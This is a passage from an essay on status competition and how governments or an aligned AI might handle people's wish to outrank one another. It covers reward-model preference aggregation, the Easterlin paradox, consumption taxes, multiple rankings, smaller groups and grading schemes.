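|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, 20 each | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Equal, 19.9 each | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Equal, 19.8 each | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unequal | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The equal policy now wins, although nobody has changed their mind or wants the new options. Halpern and colleagues consider this a practical problem because language models produce many slightly different versions of the same answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but someone must first decide what counts as similar.

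Real reward models can do worse than the Borda count. They use a limited set of adjustable numbers to score all answers, so a change that improves one score alters others too. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple model of this kind can score an answer everyone prefers below the alternative. They do not expect unanimity to be common, but the result concerns them because every standard voting rule avoids this failure.

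Losing information about how strongly people feel matters more for standing. Anna's mark against the unequal policy looks the same whether she would lose 13 points under it or a tenth of a point. If a population is split evenly between two options, a single comparison per person can't show whether everyone is nearly indifferent or half of them would be miserable, so developers can't use such data to favour the option that avoids misery. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart. How long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

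For cycles like the one in the club, the survey describes *maximal lotteries*. This rule selects a set of probabilities that no other set would beat in a majority comparison, and a draw then decides the winner. It would give each of the three orders the club voted on a probability of one third. Every member would then have the same chance of being first, but only one of them could be first after the draw.

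This research matters here because an AI government that learned people's preferences in the same way would have the same weaknesses, and it would need to know how much losing rank hurts people. None of the research tests governments, however. People who compare chatbot answers are not dividing income, and their choices probably express few preferences about rank.

An earlier proposal, in Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom* (2022), avoids some of these difficulties by requiring less of the AI system. It accepts that society often has no complete ranking of the options. People may agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about how B and C compare. Such an incomplete ranking is a *partial ordering*. Under the proposal, an AI system is socially aligned if it never acts against the rankings on which society generally agrees. Where people disagree, the ordering provides no guidance,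 and political institutions have to settle the matter or leave people free to choose for themselves.

Requiring everyone's agreement would work well for wishes that do not conflict, such as safer streets. It does not help an AI when people care only about rank, because any change in the order moves someone down, and that person will object. Korinek and Balwit suggest accepting near-universal agreement where full agreement is missing. In a group of a thousand people who care only about rank, this makes matters worse. Moving the top member to the bottom raises everyone else one place, so 99.9 per cent would support it. The AI would then demote each new top member in turn until the group was back in its original order.

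They also point out that societies often agree to allow a contest without agreeing on who should win. Two companies may compete even though one's gain in market share hurts the other. A council could treat house sizes the same way, but then Anna and Bram would both build large houses.

### What extrapolation might do with status-seekers

Korinek and Balwit cite Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as an attempt to align an AI with a whole society. Someone who wants to outrank others could reach several different conclusions about that desire after learning more and thinking longer.

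Anna might lose interest in the contest, perhaps because she had really wanted respect and found that a large house did not bring it. Or she and her rivals might still want to win but realise that they cannot all do so, and compromise. A forum participant replying to the original argument suggested that people might agree to edit their own goals, or to have artificial people occupy the low ranks. They might also agree on a fair procedure, such as a lottery. If first, second and third place are worth 10, 4 and 1 units to each of three people, a lottery gives each an average of 5. The people who are now second and third would gain, but the person who is first would lose, so even three very thoughtful people might not agree. Without an agreement, people would go on competing as they do now.

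Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay about whether future people will agree on what is good, gives reasons to doubt that longer reflection would remove such conflicts. People have to choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far to let their views change. Two people who begin with nearly the same values can end up far apart, because small differences in how they reflect can lead to larger disagreements the longer they continue. Some people may also refuse to follow what their more reflective selves recommend. Enormous wealth might not remove the conflicts either, since people could still want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has.

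Forethought is more hopeful about trade between people with different values. A person who wants to own every Roman coin with Caesar's portrait can buy most of them, because their current owners would rather have the money. Status-seekers can make similar deals with people like Carla, who would accept a low rank for a small payment, but they gain much less from dealing with one another. Forethought similarly argues that two believers who value worship but serve different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Two people who want first place on the same scale are in an even worse position, because neither can sell first place without giving up what they want most.

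The forum participant who expected a compromise also thought that high-status people would do badly under an AI that weighted everyone equally. Because building the AI might require their cooperation, he suggested giving them more influence. Where people wanted rank, the AI would preserve the existing order, and it would satisfy everyone's other goals as fully as it could.

Another participant objected that people of high status would not need this protection, since they would gain so much in other ways. A middle-class person today, he argued, probably lives better than a king did in 4000 BC. The participant who made the original argument guessed that three quarters of people would still say they would rather be the king, with a 50 per cent confidence interval of 25 to 95 per cent. Someone else cited Kim Jong Il, then ruler of North Korea, as someone who kept his country poor to keep his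 power. Others replied that he already lived in luxury, with good cognac and some 20,000 films, so he had given up little comfort for his rank. This makes him weaker evidence of how people weigh status against wealth than he first seems.

Preserving the existing order is unnecessary and, worse, arbitrary. Any change to it moves someone down, but that is true of every order. Three people can be ranked in six different orders, and if every change required unanimous consent, any of the six would stay in place once established. The only reason to favor the present order is that the people at the top of it may be able to stop the project.

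It is also unclear which ranks the AI would preserve. A woman may be near the top of her profession and near the bottom of her family. Children born later would have no rank to keep, and anyone who knew in advance when ranks would be fixed would try to climb before then. Preserving ranks would also directly conflict with some people's strongest wishes. One participant expected that very many people would want to punish a dictator who had killed members of their family. An AI that preserved his rank would have to refuse them all. It would also keep the tenant farmer below the landlord who makes him use the back door.

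## Economic growth and taxes on competitive spending

A government that cannot give everyone the top rank might hope to make everyone so much richer that they no longer mind ranking lower. Whether growth can do this depends partly on who receives the new income.

### Equal percentages and equal sums

Suppose three people earn 10, 20 and 30 thousand euros. Satisfaction is again a person's income minus *a* times the group's mean income, and *a* is 0.6. The government can either double every income or raise each one by 20 thousand euros. Both policies add 60 thousand euros in total.

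| Incomes | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: 10, 20, 30 | −2 | 8 | 18 | 24 |
| Every income doubled: 20, 40, 60 | −4 | 16 | 36 | 48 |
| 20 added to each: 30, 40, 50 | 6 | 16 | 26 | 48 |

Doubling every income makes the poorest person less satisfied, although she can buy twice as much as before. Her income rises by 10, but the mean rises by 20, which lowers her satisfaction by 0.6 × 20 = 12. If everyone gets the same sum instead, all three gain.

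The general rule follows from the formula. If every income grows by the same proportion *g*, a person's own income rises by *g* · *x* and the mean rises by *g* · *m*. Satisfaction changes by

*g* · *x* − *a* · *g* · *m* = *g* · (*x* − *a* · *m*)

Proportional growth raises satisfaction only for people whose income relative to the mean, *x*/*m*, exceeds *a*. The poorest person earns half the mean, which is below the *a* of 0.6, so she becomes less satisfied. If everyone receives an equal sum *d*, each person's satisfaction changes by *d* − *a* · *d* = (1 − *a*) · *d*, which is positive as long as *a* is below 1.

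The poorest person's loss depends on the assumption that people care about income gaps in euros. If they care about gaps in percentages, as in the logarithmic version that happiness studies use, doubling every income raises everyone's satisfaction by the same amount, 0.4 × ln 2, or about 0.28. Adding 20 thousand to each income raises the poorest person's satisfaction by about 0.68 and the richest person's by about 0.10. A government therefore shouldn't assume that the poor are hurt when all incomes grow by the same percentage. In both versions, though, the poorest person does much better when everyone's income rises by the same sum than when it rises by the same percentage.

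### The Easterlin paradox

The *Easterlin paradox*, which Boyce and colleagues tried to explain by rank, goes back to a 1974 article by the economist Richard Easterlin, whose evidence over time came only from the United States. The paradox, as researchers now usually state it for many countries, is that richer people and richer countries report more happiness at any given time, but over the long run, happiness doesn't rise faster in countries with faster economic growth.

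Comparison could explain why higher earners tend to be happier while economic growth may not make a country happier. A well-paid person is happy partly because she earns more than the people she compares herself with, but she gets no further ahead of them when the whole country grows richer.

*The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) defends the paradox with O'Connor and Easterlin's work on up to 123 countries. Even under the strongest relationship they found between growth and happiness, a country would have to grow one percentage point faster every year for about a century to raise its average happiness by one point. Nigeria's income per head grew more than fivefold between 1990 and 2012, while its average life satisfaction fell.

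Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) studied the same question in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, and their results were more favourable to growth in poor countries. They followed 106 countries from year to year between 2009 and 2019, using a worldwide Gallup survey in which people rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. A doubling of income per head was associated with a rise of about 0.6 points in low-income countries, but they found no significant effect in high-income countries.

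The finding of "no significant effect" in rich countries does not rule out a benefit from growth. In the simplest analysis by Oparina and colleagues, the estimate for rich countries was larger than the one for poor countries, but so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero. It shrank when they allowed for unemployment, health, corruption, social support and other conditions. Growth may help people partly by improving some of these conditions. If a richer country builds better hospitals and its people live longer, an analysis that holds health constant leaves out that benefit.

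O'Connor objects that year-to-year comparisons mostly reflect the business cycle. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so income and happiness can move together for a decade without any lasting change in a country's growth or happiness. This worry is reasonable for an 11-year survey, and Oparina and colleagues warn that their series is short. But the two studies still disagree about poor countries. O'Connor and Easterlin found no significant relationship in the long-run trends of 71 less-developed countries either.

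The happiness scale itself may also have changed. Suppose a woman rates her life 7 in 1960 and 7 again in 1980, but says in 1980 that her life in 1960 was a 5. She may remember 1960 as worse than it felt and be no happier now. Psychologists call this the *hedonic treadmill*, because people's expectations rise as fast as their circumstances improve. Or she may remember 1960 correctly but now rate her life more strictly, because she knows how much better a life can be. With this change, called *rescaling*, her 7 from 1960 would equal a 5 on her present scale, and she would have become happier by 2 points.

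Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, used such memories to correct American answers from 1959 to 2008. Corrected well-being rose substantially, which removes the paradox, though how closely it tracked income per head depended on how they assumed people rescale. However, this result assumes that people do rescale, and Prati and Senik acknowledge that nobody has managed to separate rescaling from the treadmill. *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* proposes a test using five major life events. If the scale has stretched, the same event should change people's answers less than it once did.

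One reason to take rescaling seriously is that Ukrainians reported about the same average life satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, although Russia had invaded in between. It is hard to believe that the war made no difference to how well their lives were going. If average reported satisfaction can fail to reflect the effects of an invasion, it can probably fail to reflect several decades of rising prosperity too.

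Even if the paradox is real, comparison need not be the main cause. Growth can bring congestion and pollution, and people may trust one another less. In China, rising unemployment and cuts to welfare may have cancelled out the benefits of very fast growth. O'Connor also cites work by Mikucka and colleagues, who found that happiness was more likely to rise with growth when income inequality was stable or falling and social trust did not decline. Income comparison could explain this pattern, but so could an extra euro mattering more to the poor than to the rich.

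### Positional goods in a rich world

Hirsch predicted that positional competition would take up a growing share of people's spending. As factories and farms become more productive, a household needs a smaller part of its income for food, clothes and furniture. It can use the rest to bid for things whose supply hardly grows, such as a house in the best street.

Suppose a household earns 100 thousand euros, spends 60 thousand on ordinary goods and uses the other 40 thousand to compete for a good address. If its income doubles, it may want only 80 thousand euros' worth of ordinary goods. That leaves 120 thousand for the address, so the positional share of its spending rises from 40 to 60 per cent. If every household does the same, they all pay three times as much for the same addresses.

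The prediction may fail if richer people spend their additional money on medical care or longer holidays, where relative position seems to matter less. But it suggests that even enormous wealth might leave people competing for relative standing.

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Bostrom (2024) imagines wealth on that scale and asks what people would live for in a "solved world", where superintelligent machines have made human labour unnecessary. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, an article about the book, applies Hirsch's prediction to this future. Even if machines did all economically valuable work at almost no cost, land would still be limited, and people could spend much of their new wealth on housing. They would also still want to surpass one another, or to have tickets to an event that others couldn't get into.

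Bostrom regards some of this competition as a failure of coordination. If everyone agreed to stop, they would all have more time for better things. Anna and Bram's building race is a good example. Other contests are worth having for their own sake. Interest in chess has grown since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, according to The Economist, even though no human can now be the best player on Earth. The players seem to care about beating other people, which they can still do when a machine plays better than they do, though the machine can't make all of them winners.

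The wish for status might even keep people in work. If every household owned a machine that could make any object for free, a pair of designer trainers that now costs €870 would no longer impress anyone, because everybody could have an identical pair. People who wanted to stand out would need something scarce, and other people's time would still be scarce. They might want a table that took a carpenter a month to make, or a dinner with a human cook and waiters. The carpenter and the cook would want something in return, such as money to spend on other people's time, so there would still be wages and jobs.

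Machines make furniture and shirts more cheaply than people can, but buyers already pay more for hand-made versions, sometimes because of their small flaws. Some shirtmakers offer to embroider the customer's initials on factory-made shirts, which makes them look hand-made.

The argument holds only if buyers can tell human work from a perfect copy, which might take certificates and inspectors. Buyers must also prefer human work to other scarce things that don't provide jobs, such as old paintings or a view of the sea. The argument would also fail if the machine could make additional people, because human time would no longer be scarce.

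If the prediction is correct, it is better news about employment than about standing. The hours of service people receive must equal the hours others work to provide it, so people can't, on average, receive more hours of service than they give. A household can have ten full-time servants only if ten people serve it, so not every household can have ten.

### When technical progress could lower welfare

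Bosworth and Snower (2021) go further in *Technological Advance, Social Fragmentation and Welfare*, describing how new technology could make people worse off overall. Their model depends on the idea that technology makes it much quicker to produce a car but hardly any quicker to be a good friend.

In the model, people belong to groups. They cooperate with members of their own group and compare themselves only with outsiders. In its simplest version, the size of a group, as a share of the population, is

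*N* = α / (β · π · *s*)

Here α measures how much people gain from the ties within their group, β is productivity in making market goods, π is the pleasure of having more than an outsider, and *s* is the share of market goods that serve status. If productivity doubles, groups shrink to half their size, because people have more to gain from outdoing others and so admit fewer people to the group within which they don't compete.

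Higher productivity then has three effects on welfare:

- People have more ordinary goods, which is a gain.
- They have fewer close ties, which is a loss.
- They compare themselves with more people, which is also a loss if envy hurts more than pride pleases.

Technical progress raises welfare less when status goods make up more of what the economy produces. Above some share, it lowers welfare.

Bosworth and Snower roughly estimated this threshold for the United Kingdom. They used surveys of life satisfaction to value an average Briton's social life at about £172,000 a year, and compared this with a median income of about £42,500. They concluded that growth lowers welfare if status goods make up more than 36 per cent of all goods. They also cite an estimate that status goods make up at least 20 per cent of consumption, so the country could be on either side of the threshold.

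The 64 per cent threshold does not seem to follow from the paper's own numbers. The formula multiplies the value of social ties relative to income (1.42 in the paper) by a factor for envy and pride (1.375 with the paper's values). The result is about 1.95, but the threshold is a share, so it cannot exceed 1. Taken literally, a threshold of 1.95 would mean that growth lowers British welfare even if no goods serve status.

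The model also assumes that people don't compare themselves with their friends. Studies by Luttmer and by Card and colleagues suggest that they do, since people reacted to neighbours they socialised with and to colleagues in their own departments. If people compete most with those close to them, smaller social circles might lead to less comparison instead of more. The model still shows that growth *can* lower welfare under clear assumptions, but it gives little reason to believe that growth does so in Britain.

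Bosworth and Snower don't want to stop technical progress either. They would support local communities and reduce the share of status goods. A government could reduce that share by taxing luxuries or by allowing firms to mass-produce copies of them. A tax works if people buy fewer gold watches when the price rises. But if they want the watch because it is expensive, a tax may make it more attractive, and cheap copies would do more to end the competition.

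### A tax on the larger house

The earlier example of the two neighbours shows what a tax can do in the simpler case, where a higher price discourages spending. Building a big house lowered a neighbour's satisfaction by 4 units, while having the bigger house raised it by 6 and having the smaller one lowered it by 6. Both neighbours built big and ended up at −4.

Suppose the council charges a tax of *t* units on a big house. If Bram builds small, Anna gets 0 from a small house and 2 − *t* from a big one. If Bram builds big, she gets −6 from a small house and −4 − *t* from a big one. In both cases, the small house is better for her if *t* is greater than 2. The same is true for Bram. With a tax of 3, the table looks like this, with Anna's satisfaction first.

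| | Bram builds small | Bram builds big |
|---|---|---|
| Anna builds small | 0, 0 | −6, −1 |
| Anna builds big | −1, −6 | −7, −7 |

Both now build small houses, and each is 4 units better off than without the tax. The council collects nothing, because nobody builds a big house. It doesn't forbid big houses either, so Anna can still build one if it matters enough to her. With a tax of 1, both would still build big houses, and the council would collect money without preventing any waste.

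The tax saves the cost of competing, but nobody ends up ahead. Anna wanted a larger house than Bram's, and hers is now exactly the same size. If both wanted only not to fall behind the other, the tax would satisfy them at a lower cost than building would.

The tax can also burden people who aren't competing. Suppose Carla has four children and doesn't care what her neighbours have. A big house would be worth 1 unit more to her than it costs, so the tax of 3 stops her from building it. The council could exempt large families, but then it has to decide whose reasons for wanting space are good enough, and Bram may claim that he needs a music room to avoid the tax.

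### Frank's progressive consumption tax

The Cornell economist Robert Frank argued in *Luxury Fever* (1999) for a tax that would reduce such competition without requiring officials to judge individual purchases. Each household would report its income and how much it had saved that year. The difference is what it spent. The household would subtract a large standard allowance and pay tax on the rest, at rates that rise with spending.

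A household that earns 200 thousand euros, saves 50 thousand and has an allowance of 30 thousand would pay tax on the remaining 120 thousand. A poor household that spends less than its allowance would pay nothing. For the highest spenders, the rate on additional spending could reach 100 per cent or more. At a rate of 100 per cent, a very rich family with 2 million euros for a mansion extension could spend 1 million on the extension and would pay the other million in tax. If all such families halved their extensions, their mansions would keep the same order of size, and the government would have money for things that everyone can use. In one of Frank's later examples, a rich driver would be better off with a cheaper sports car on smooth roads than with a more expensive one on roads full of potholes.

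Frank has two reasons for making the rates progressive. A flat charge high enough to stop Anna would have little effect on a millionaire, and spending at the top affects people further down. Frank, Levine and Dijk described this second effect in 2014 as an *expenditure cascade*. When the richest build larger houses, people just below them build larger ones too, and so on down the scale, until families with no more income than before feel their homes are too small.

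Libertarian critics say that a purchase doesn't wrong a neighbour who merely envies it, and Harsanyi would have agreed that envy gives the neighbour no claim. But Frank's argument doesn't depend entirely on envy. Where good schools are in expensive districts, parents who don't keep up with other families' spending on houses may have to send their children to worse schools, even if they envy no one.

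A more serious problem is that the tax covers all spending above the allowance, whether or not it is competitive. In the surveys by Solnick and Hemenway, relative position mattered little for health and safety, yet Frank's tax would apply to surgery and yachts alike unless the law exempted surgery. A tax on luxuries alone would be better targeted, but officials would have to list the taxed goods, and makers of expensive goods would have a strong incentive to design new ones that weren't on the list.

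People might also move the competition to something the tax doesn't cover. Frank's tax exempts savings, which should encourage investment but would also let the rich build up larger fortunes. Those who care about their place on a list of billionaires would compete by saving. Others might compete through political influence, working hours, or their children's exam results. Some of these contests do less harm than building mansions, and some do more. A government could add a tax on wealth or inheritance to limit competition through saving.

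Switching from taxing income to taxing spending would also hurt retired people who saved out of taxed income, because they would pay tax again when they spent their savings. A government could phase the new tax in or exempt old savings, but the exemption would be expensive and would mostly benefit people with large savings.

Nobody knows the right tax rate. It should depend on how much one person's spending harms others, and estimates of that harm vary widely. If part of the harm is actually anger about unfair pay, taxing everyone's spending won't remove the anger.

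### Taxes when the government ignores comparison

A government that disregards people's concern for relative consumption can still have reason to tax competitive spending. *Paternalism against Veblen* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2018) compares the best income taxes for a government that respects this concern with those for a government that doesn't. The title refers to Thorstein Veblen, the economist who described spending for show as "conspicuous consumption". The two governments often arrive at very similar rules for how much to tax an additional euro of income, and in some cases at identical ones.

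The formula *u* = *x* − *a* · *m* can show why. It can be rewritten as

*u* = (1 − *a*) · *x* + *a* · (*x* − *m*)

The first part is the value a person gets from her income regardless of what others have, and the second is the value she gets from having more than the mean. If *a* is 0.6, an additional euro is worth 0.4 to her for what it buys and 0.6 for improving her relative standing.

Suppose she lives in a large population and earns one euro more. A government that respects comparisons counts her full gain of 1 and subtracts the 0.6 that everyone else together loses because the mean has risen, which leaves a net gain of 0.4. Because her success hurts others, it taxes the euro at 60 per cent, so that she keeps 0.4 and weighs her effort against the net gain. A government that disregards comparisons counts neither the others' loss nor her gain in standing, so it also values the euro at 0.4.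 It sets the same tax, but does so because it thinks she works too hard for standing, which it thinks shouldn't count.

The second government is therefore paternalistic, because it overrules her view of what her own income is worth to her. If it ignored other people's complaints but accepted her valuation, it would count the euro at 1 and have no reason for this tax. In Anna and Bram's case, a council can ignore Bram's objection without deciding that Anna is wrong to want the larger house.

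The two governments would also choose different taxes when people care about standing to different degrees. Suppose a third of a large population is like Anna, with a weight of 0.9, a third is like Bram, with 0.5, and a third is like Carla, with 0. Each additional euro that anyone earns then harms other people by the equivalent of about 0.47 euros in total, so the government that respects comparisons taxes everyone at 47 per cent. Carla pays too, because other people mind her income. The government that disregards comparisons would like to tax Anna at 90 per cent, Bram at 50 and Carla at nothing, since only Anna and Bram overvalue their earnings. No tax office could charge those rates for long, because Anna could lower hers by claiming not to care what Carla earns.

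## Redesigning the rankings people compare themselves by

Taxes make competition for standing more expensive but leave the ranking as it is. A government could also try to change the ranking by encouraging people to compare themselves on more scales or in smaller groups, or by sorting them into fewer grades.

### More scales of comparison

Suppose Anna, Bram and Carla live in a village that admires three skills.

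| | Music | Football | Carpentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Bram | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Carla | 5 | 4 | 9 |

If the village cared only about music, Anna would be first and Bram last. Because it values three skills, each of them is first at something, although nobody has improved. Each is also last at something, so the extra rankings help only if people care most about what they do well.

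Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, argued that life over time is not a constant-sum game, because talented people's abilities also benefit others. He thought self-esteem was harder to spread, since people judge how well they do something by how well others do it. He suggested that a society should have no common weighting of the things people compare. If people disagree about which skills matter, more of them can find one they are good at and that at least some others admire.

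In the village, suppose Anna counts music three times, football twice and carpentry once. By her weights, she scores 27 + 10 + 4 = 41, Bram scores 35 and Carla scores 32. Bram counts football three times, carpentry twice and music once, while Carla counts carpentry three times, music twice and football once.

| Whose weighting | Anna's total | Bram's total | Carla's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | 41 | 35 | 32 |
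| Bram's | 32 | 41 | 35 |
| Carla's | 35 | 32 | 41 |

Each of the three comes first by their own weighting. Two of them put Anna above Bram, two put Bram above Carla, and two put Carla above Anna, which is Condorcet's cycle again. The cycle is a problem for a government that needs a decision, but it helps here because the village has no agreed ranking that puts someone last.

The benefit disappears if everyone adopts Anna's weighting. Everyone then gets the same totals, 41, 35 and 32, and the village has a single ranking again, even though each of the three is still the best at something. *Six Struggles Surrounding Status* describes status as a widely shared estimate of esteem, a weighted average of many admired features. If that is right, people who want status want to rank high by a shared weighting, and coming first in a ranking that only they care about will not satisfy them.

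The same essay points out that the weights change over time. If carpentry counted three times and music only once, the totals would be 31 for Anna, 37 for Bram and 40 for Carla, so Anna would fall from first to last without playing any worse. She therefore has a reason to spend time persuading the village that music matters, and Carla has a reason to argue for carpentry. Competition over the weights can replace some of the competition in the skills.

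In the forum debate about friendly AI, one participant thought that if people care about different rankings, everyone can rise in a favourite one and gain more than others lose. Another doubted that people have much choice about which rankings they care about. He asked why someone who could stop caring about part of the ranking couldn't stop caring about all of it. He also doubted that the best player of an online game is fully content with being the best at it.

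Having several scales to rank themselves by may at least make people less aggressive. *The Melancholy of Subculture Society*, an essay by the writer Gwern, quotes a conversation between the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Lanier had noticed while working with former gang members in Oakland, California, that people with several overlapping hierarchies fought less with those above them. Pinker mentioned studies that found more violence where people are confined to one hierarchy. For example, he said, if another driver insults him, he can remember that he is a professor at Harvard.

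The example works because Pinker can remember that he ranks very high elsewhere. A driver who also ranks near the bottom at work, at his sports club and among his brothers gets no comfort from having more rankings.

### Why some people rank low on every scale

The scores in the village were convenient because all three people had 18 points in total. In reality, children who do well at mathematics tend to do well at languages too, and their parents may also be able to pay for piano lessons.

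Suppose a million people compare themselves on ten scales, and each is satisfied if they are above the median on at least one. If the ten scores are independent, the chance of being below the median on all of them is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so only about 1,000 people would be dissatisfied.

Suppose each score is the sum of a general advantage or disadvantage, which affects all ten scales equally, and a knack for that particular activity. If both parts vary equally and symmetrically around zero, the chance of being below the median on all ten scales rises to 1 in 11, or about 91,000 people. This is because a person is below the median on every scale if their general disadvantage is larger than each of their ten knacks. The disadvantage and the knacks are like eleven random draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest.

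Adding scales still helps, but slowly. With a hundred scales, a person has a 1 in 101 chance of being below the median on all of them, so almost 10,000 people would be.

An idea in Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) would reduce this problem. Walzer thought that each kind of good, such as political office, medical care or education, forms its own sphere with its own principles of distribution. He called a society *complexly equal* if success in one sphere gives a person no advantage in another. One citizen may win an election against another, but winning must not get her better medical care or a place for her children at a better school. Walzer's rule would shrink the part of the calculation's general advantage that consists of money and connections. It would do nothing about health or intelligence, which also help people in many spheres.

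A review in The New York Review of Books described the result as a relaxed and agreeable vision, in which citizens would not need to compare their overall situations and so need not worry that some people have yachts and others not even a rowboat. But while a government can stop the yacht owner from buying an election or a hospital bed, it can't stop his neighbours from adding up everything he has and comparing it with their own. The philosopher Richard Arneson also objected that keeping the spheres apart is unrealistic.

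Knoll (2019), in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, reads complex equality as equal freedom from domination. This aim is more modest than making everybody content with their standing, and easier to achieve. A landlord can stay richer than his tenant, and the village can keep admiring his house, as long as his money doesn't also let him decide the tenant's court case.

Adding rankings helps even less when people want to be first. A ranking without ties has only one first place, so a million people need at least a million rankings for each to be first in one. If there are a million rankings and each person cares about only one, each ranking has one competitor on average. A woman who is hundredth in a town of 10,000 at ten different things is in the top 1 per cent at all of them, but she may not find that remarkable, though it is. The forum participant who defended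 multiple rankings admitted that being hundredth on a list may feel less good the more lists there are.

In *Polycentric Status Contests*, the economist Vlad Tarko argues that markets tend to create new rankings. He models how suppliers respond when the price of a positional good changes. If membership of a city's only prestigious golf club becomes very expensive, for example, somebody can open a rival club or make sailing fashionable. In his model, markets tend to break up the worst kinds of positional goods into competing hierarchies and turn some damaging contests into more useful ones. Governments, by contrast, often prop up a single hierarchy.

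That prediction suggests an easy policy to try before designing new rankings. A government could stop endorsing old ones, for instance by not publishing an official league table of schools. But the model is about which hierarchies form, and people at the bottom of several competing hierarchies may be no happier than people at the bottom of one. Markets also price nearly everything, which makes money a convenient common scale.

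### Smaller groups

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) that people care most about their rank among those close to them. Luttmer's finding that neighbours' earnings mattered more to people who socialised with a neighbour supports this. People can therefore improve their standing by choosing whom to be near, as when an average swimmer in a national squad joins a village club and becomes its best. People may have to give something up for a higher rank, as Carla did when she accepted lower pay to rank above Dirk.

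Yudkowsky discussed the right size for such groups in *Dunbar's Function*. The title refers to the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who estimated from brain and group sizes in other primates that human groups would have about 150 members. Yudkowsky thought that number was more or less bogus if taken literally, and noted that a typical hunter-gatherer band had 30 to 50. He argued that people now compare themselves with far more others than their minds can easily handle. Hardly anyone is likely to meet Bill Gates or Angelina Jolie on a given day, but the media report on the very rich and the very beautiful as if they were a large part of the population.

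In a community the size of a band, it would be easier to be the best at something important. Yudkowsky added that the activity should not be contrived. Being the best at the board game Go means something if many people play it, while being the best at tennis with a football is easier but feels artificial. He called a speciality *natural* if it would arise even without crowds trying to distinguish themselves. He guessed that the modern world has many more than 50 natural specialities but far fewer than six billion, which was roughly the world's population when he wrote.

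Gwern's essay, *The Melancholy of Subculture Society*, describes such communities on the internet. In a worldwide culture that respected only money, nearly everyone would feel like a failure beside the billionaires. A programmer can avoid this by comparing herself only with other programmers, or only with Haskell programmers. Someone who cares more about the English Wikipedia than about American culture has a few thousand competitors instead of 300 million. Gwern thought that even being at the bottom there would be fine, as long as he knew where he was. Members of a small community can also know each other's names and praise achievements that outsiders would not understand.

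Making groups smaller does not remove the low places, however. If a town divides 1,000 people into 20 clubs of 50, it has 20 people in first place instead of one, but also 20 in last place. The person who ranked last in the whole town now has 49 people above her instead of 999. She gains a lot if she cares how many people are above her, but nothing if she cares what share of the others are, because everyone else in her club still ranks higher.

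The groups themselves also have a ranking. Suppose nine people with different incomes live on three streets, with the three poorest on one, the three richest on another and the other three on the third. Each person gets a score for their place on their street, which is the number of poorer neighbours minus the number of richer ones. Their total also includes a score for the street, which is the number of poorer streets minus the number of richer ones.

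| | Lowest earner on the street | Middle earner | Highest earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest street | −2 − 2 = −4 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Middle street | −2 + 0 = −2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Richest street | −2 + 2 = 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The highest earner on the poorest street scores +2 if he thinks only about his neighbours. Once he thinks about the other streets too, his score falls to 0, the same as the lowest earner on the richest street.

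People do compare themselves with others outside their immediate group, and the most successful may do so most. A reader of *Dunbar's Function* who worked at a university wrote that academics specialise until they find a pond small enough for them to be a big fish in, but that the stars he knew best thought of the world as made up of other high-achieving academics and "assorted debris". The Californian salary experiment gives this some support. Faculty members above the median became significantly more satisfied only when Card and colleagues compared them with faculty across the campus, which suggests that their department was not the group that mattered to them.

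Another reader thought migration was evidence against the whole idea, since millions of people move to richer countries where they rank lower. A Canadian replied that migrants come for the chance to rise, but also knew immigrants who earned more after they arrived and were still despondent for a while because they had lost social position, like an Indian doctor who ends up doing routine programming. Both observations could be true, since people may accept a lower rank because income matters to them too, and still mind the rank.

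Retreating into a small group also has drawbacks. Gwern notes in the essay that because time is limited, someone who tries to succeed both in mainstream culture and in a demanding hobby will probably do badly at both. Some people therefore give up one of them. Gwern connects this with the *hikikomori*, people in Japan who withdraw from nearly all personal contact. Gwern also concedes that dividing a culture might just divide the available status, so that the admiration of a few thousand editors is worth less than that of a nation.

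### Fewer grades

Rulers have long sorted people into grades. Solon divided the people of Attica into four classes according to how much grain, oil and other produce they had. *Contests for Status* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2005) mentions this and a more recent example, the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, which offered eight grades of membership to corporate donors and ten to individuals.

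They measure status by the score introduced earlier, the number of people below minus the number above. These scores always add up to zero across a group, so grading only changes how the advantage and disadvantage are spread. With five people in five grades, the scores are +4, +2, 0, −2 and −4. If one person holds the top grade and the other four share the grade below, that person gets +4 and the others get −1 each, since only one person is above them. If four people share the top grade and one is below, the four get +1 each and the fifth gets −4, which is roughly what happens when a teacher fails a single pupil. If all five share a single grade, everyone gets 0.

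The total is zero because having someone above counts exactly as much as having someone below. Boyce and colleagues' best estimate was that people above count 1.75 times as much. With that figure as an illustration, the total is −7.5 for five grades, −3 for one top place, and 0 for a single grade. Each pair of people in different grades lowers the total by 0.75, so a government that wants the highest total should have as few such pairs as possible.

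Moldovanu and colleagues were looking for something else. They wanted to know which grades make people work hardest. In their model, each person knows their own ability but not the others', everyone chooses how much effort to make, and the organiser sorts them into grades by effort. An effort of *x* costs a person of ability *c* an amount *x*/*c*, so half the ability means twice the cost. They prove three things about the grades that produce the most effort:

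- The top grade should contain exactly one person, whatever the abilities are.
- If very high ability is rare enough, everybody should have a separate grade. The technical condition is an *increasing failure rate*, which means that the higher the level of ability one looks at, the larger the share of those who reach it but get hardly any further.
- If the second-weakest person is likely to be much abler than the weakest, it is better to merge at least some grades.

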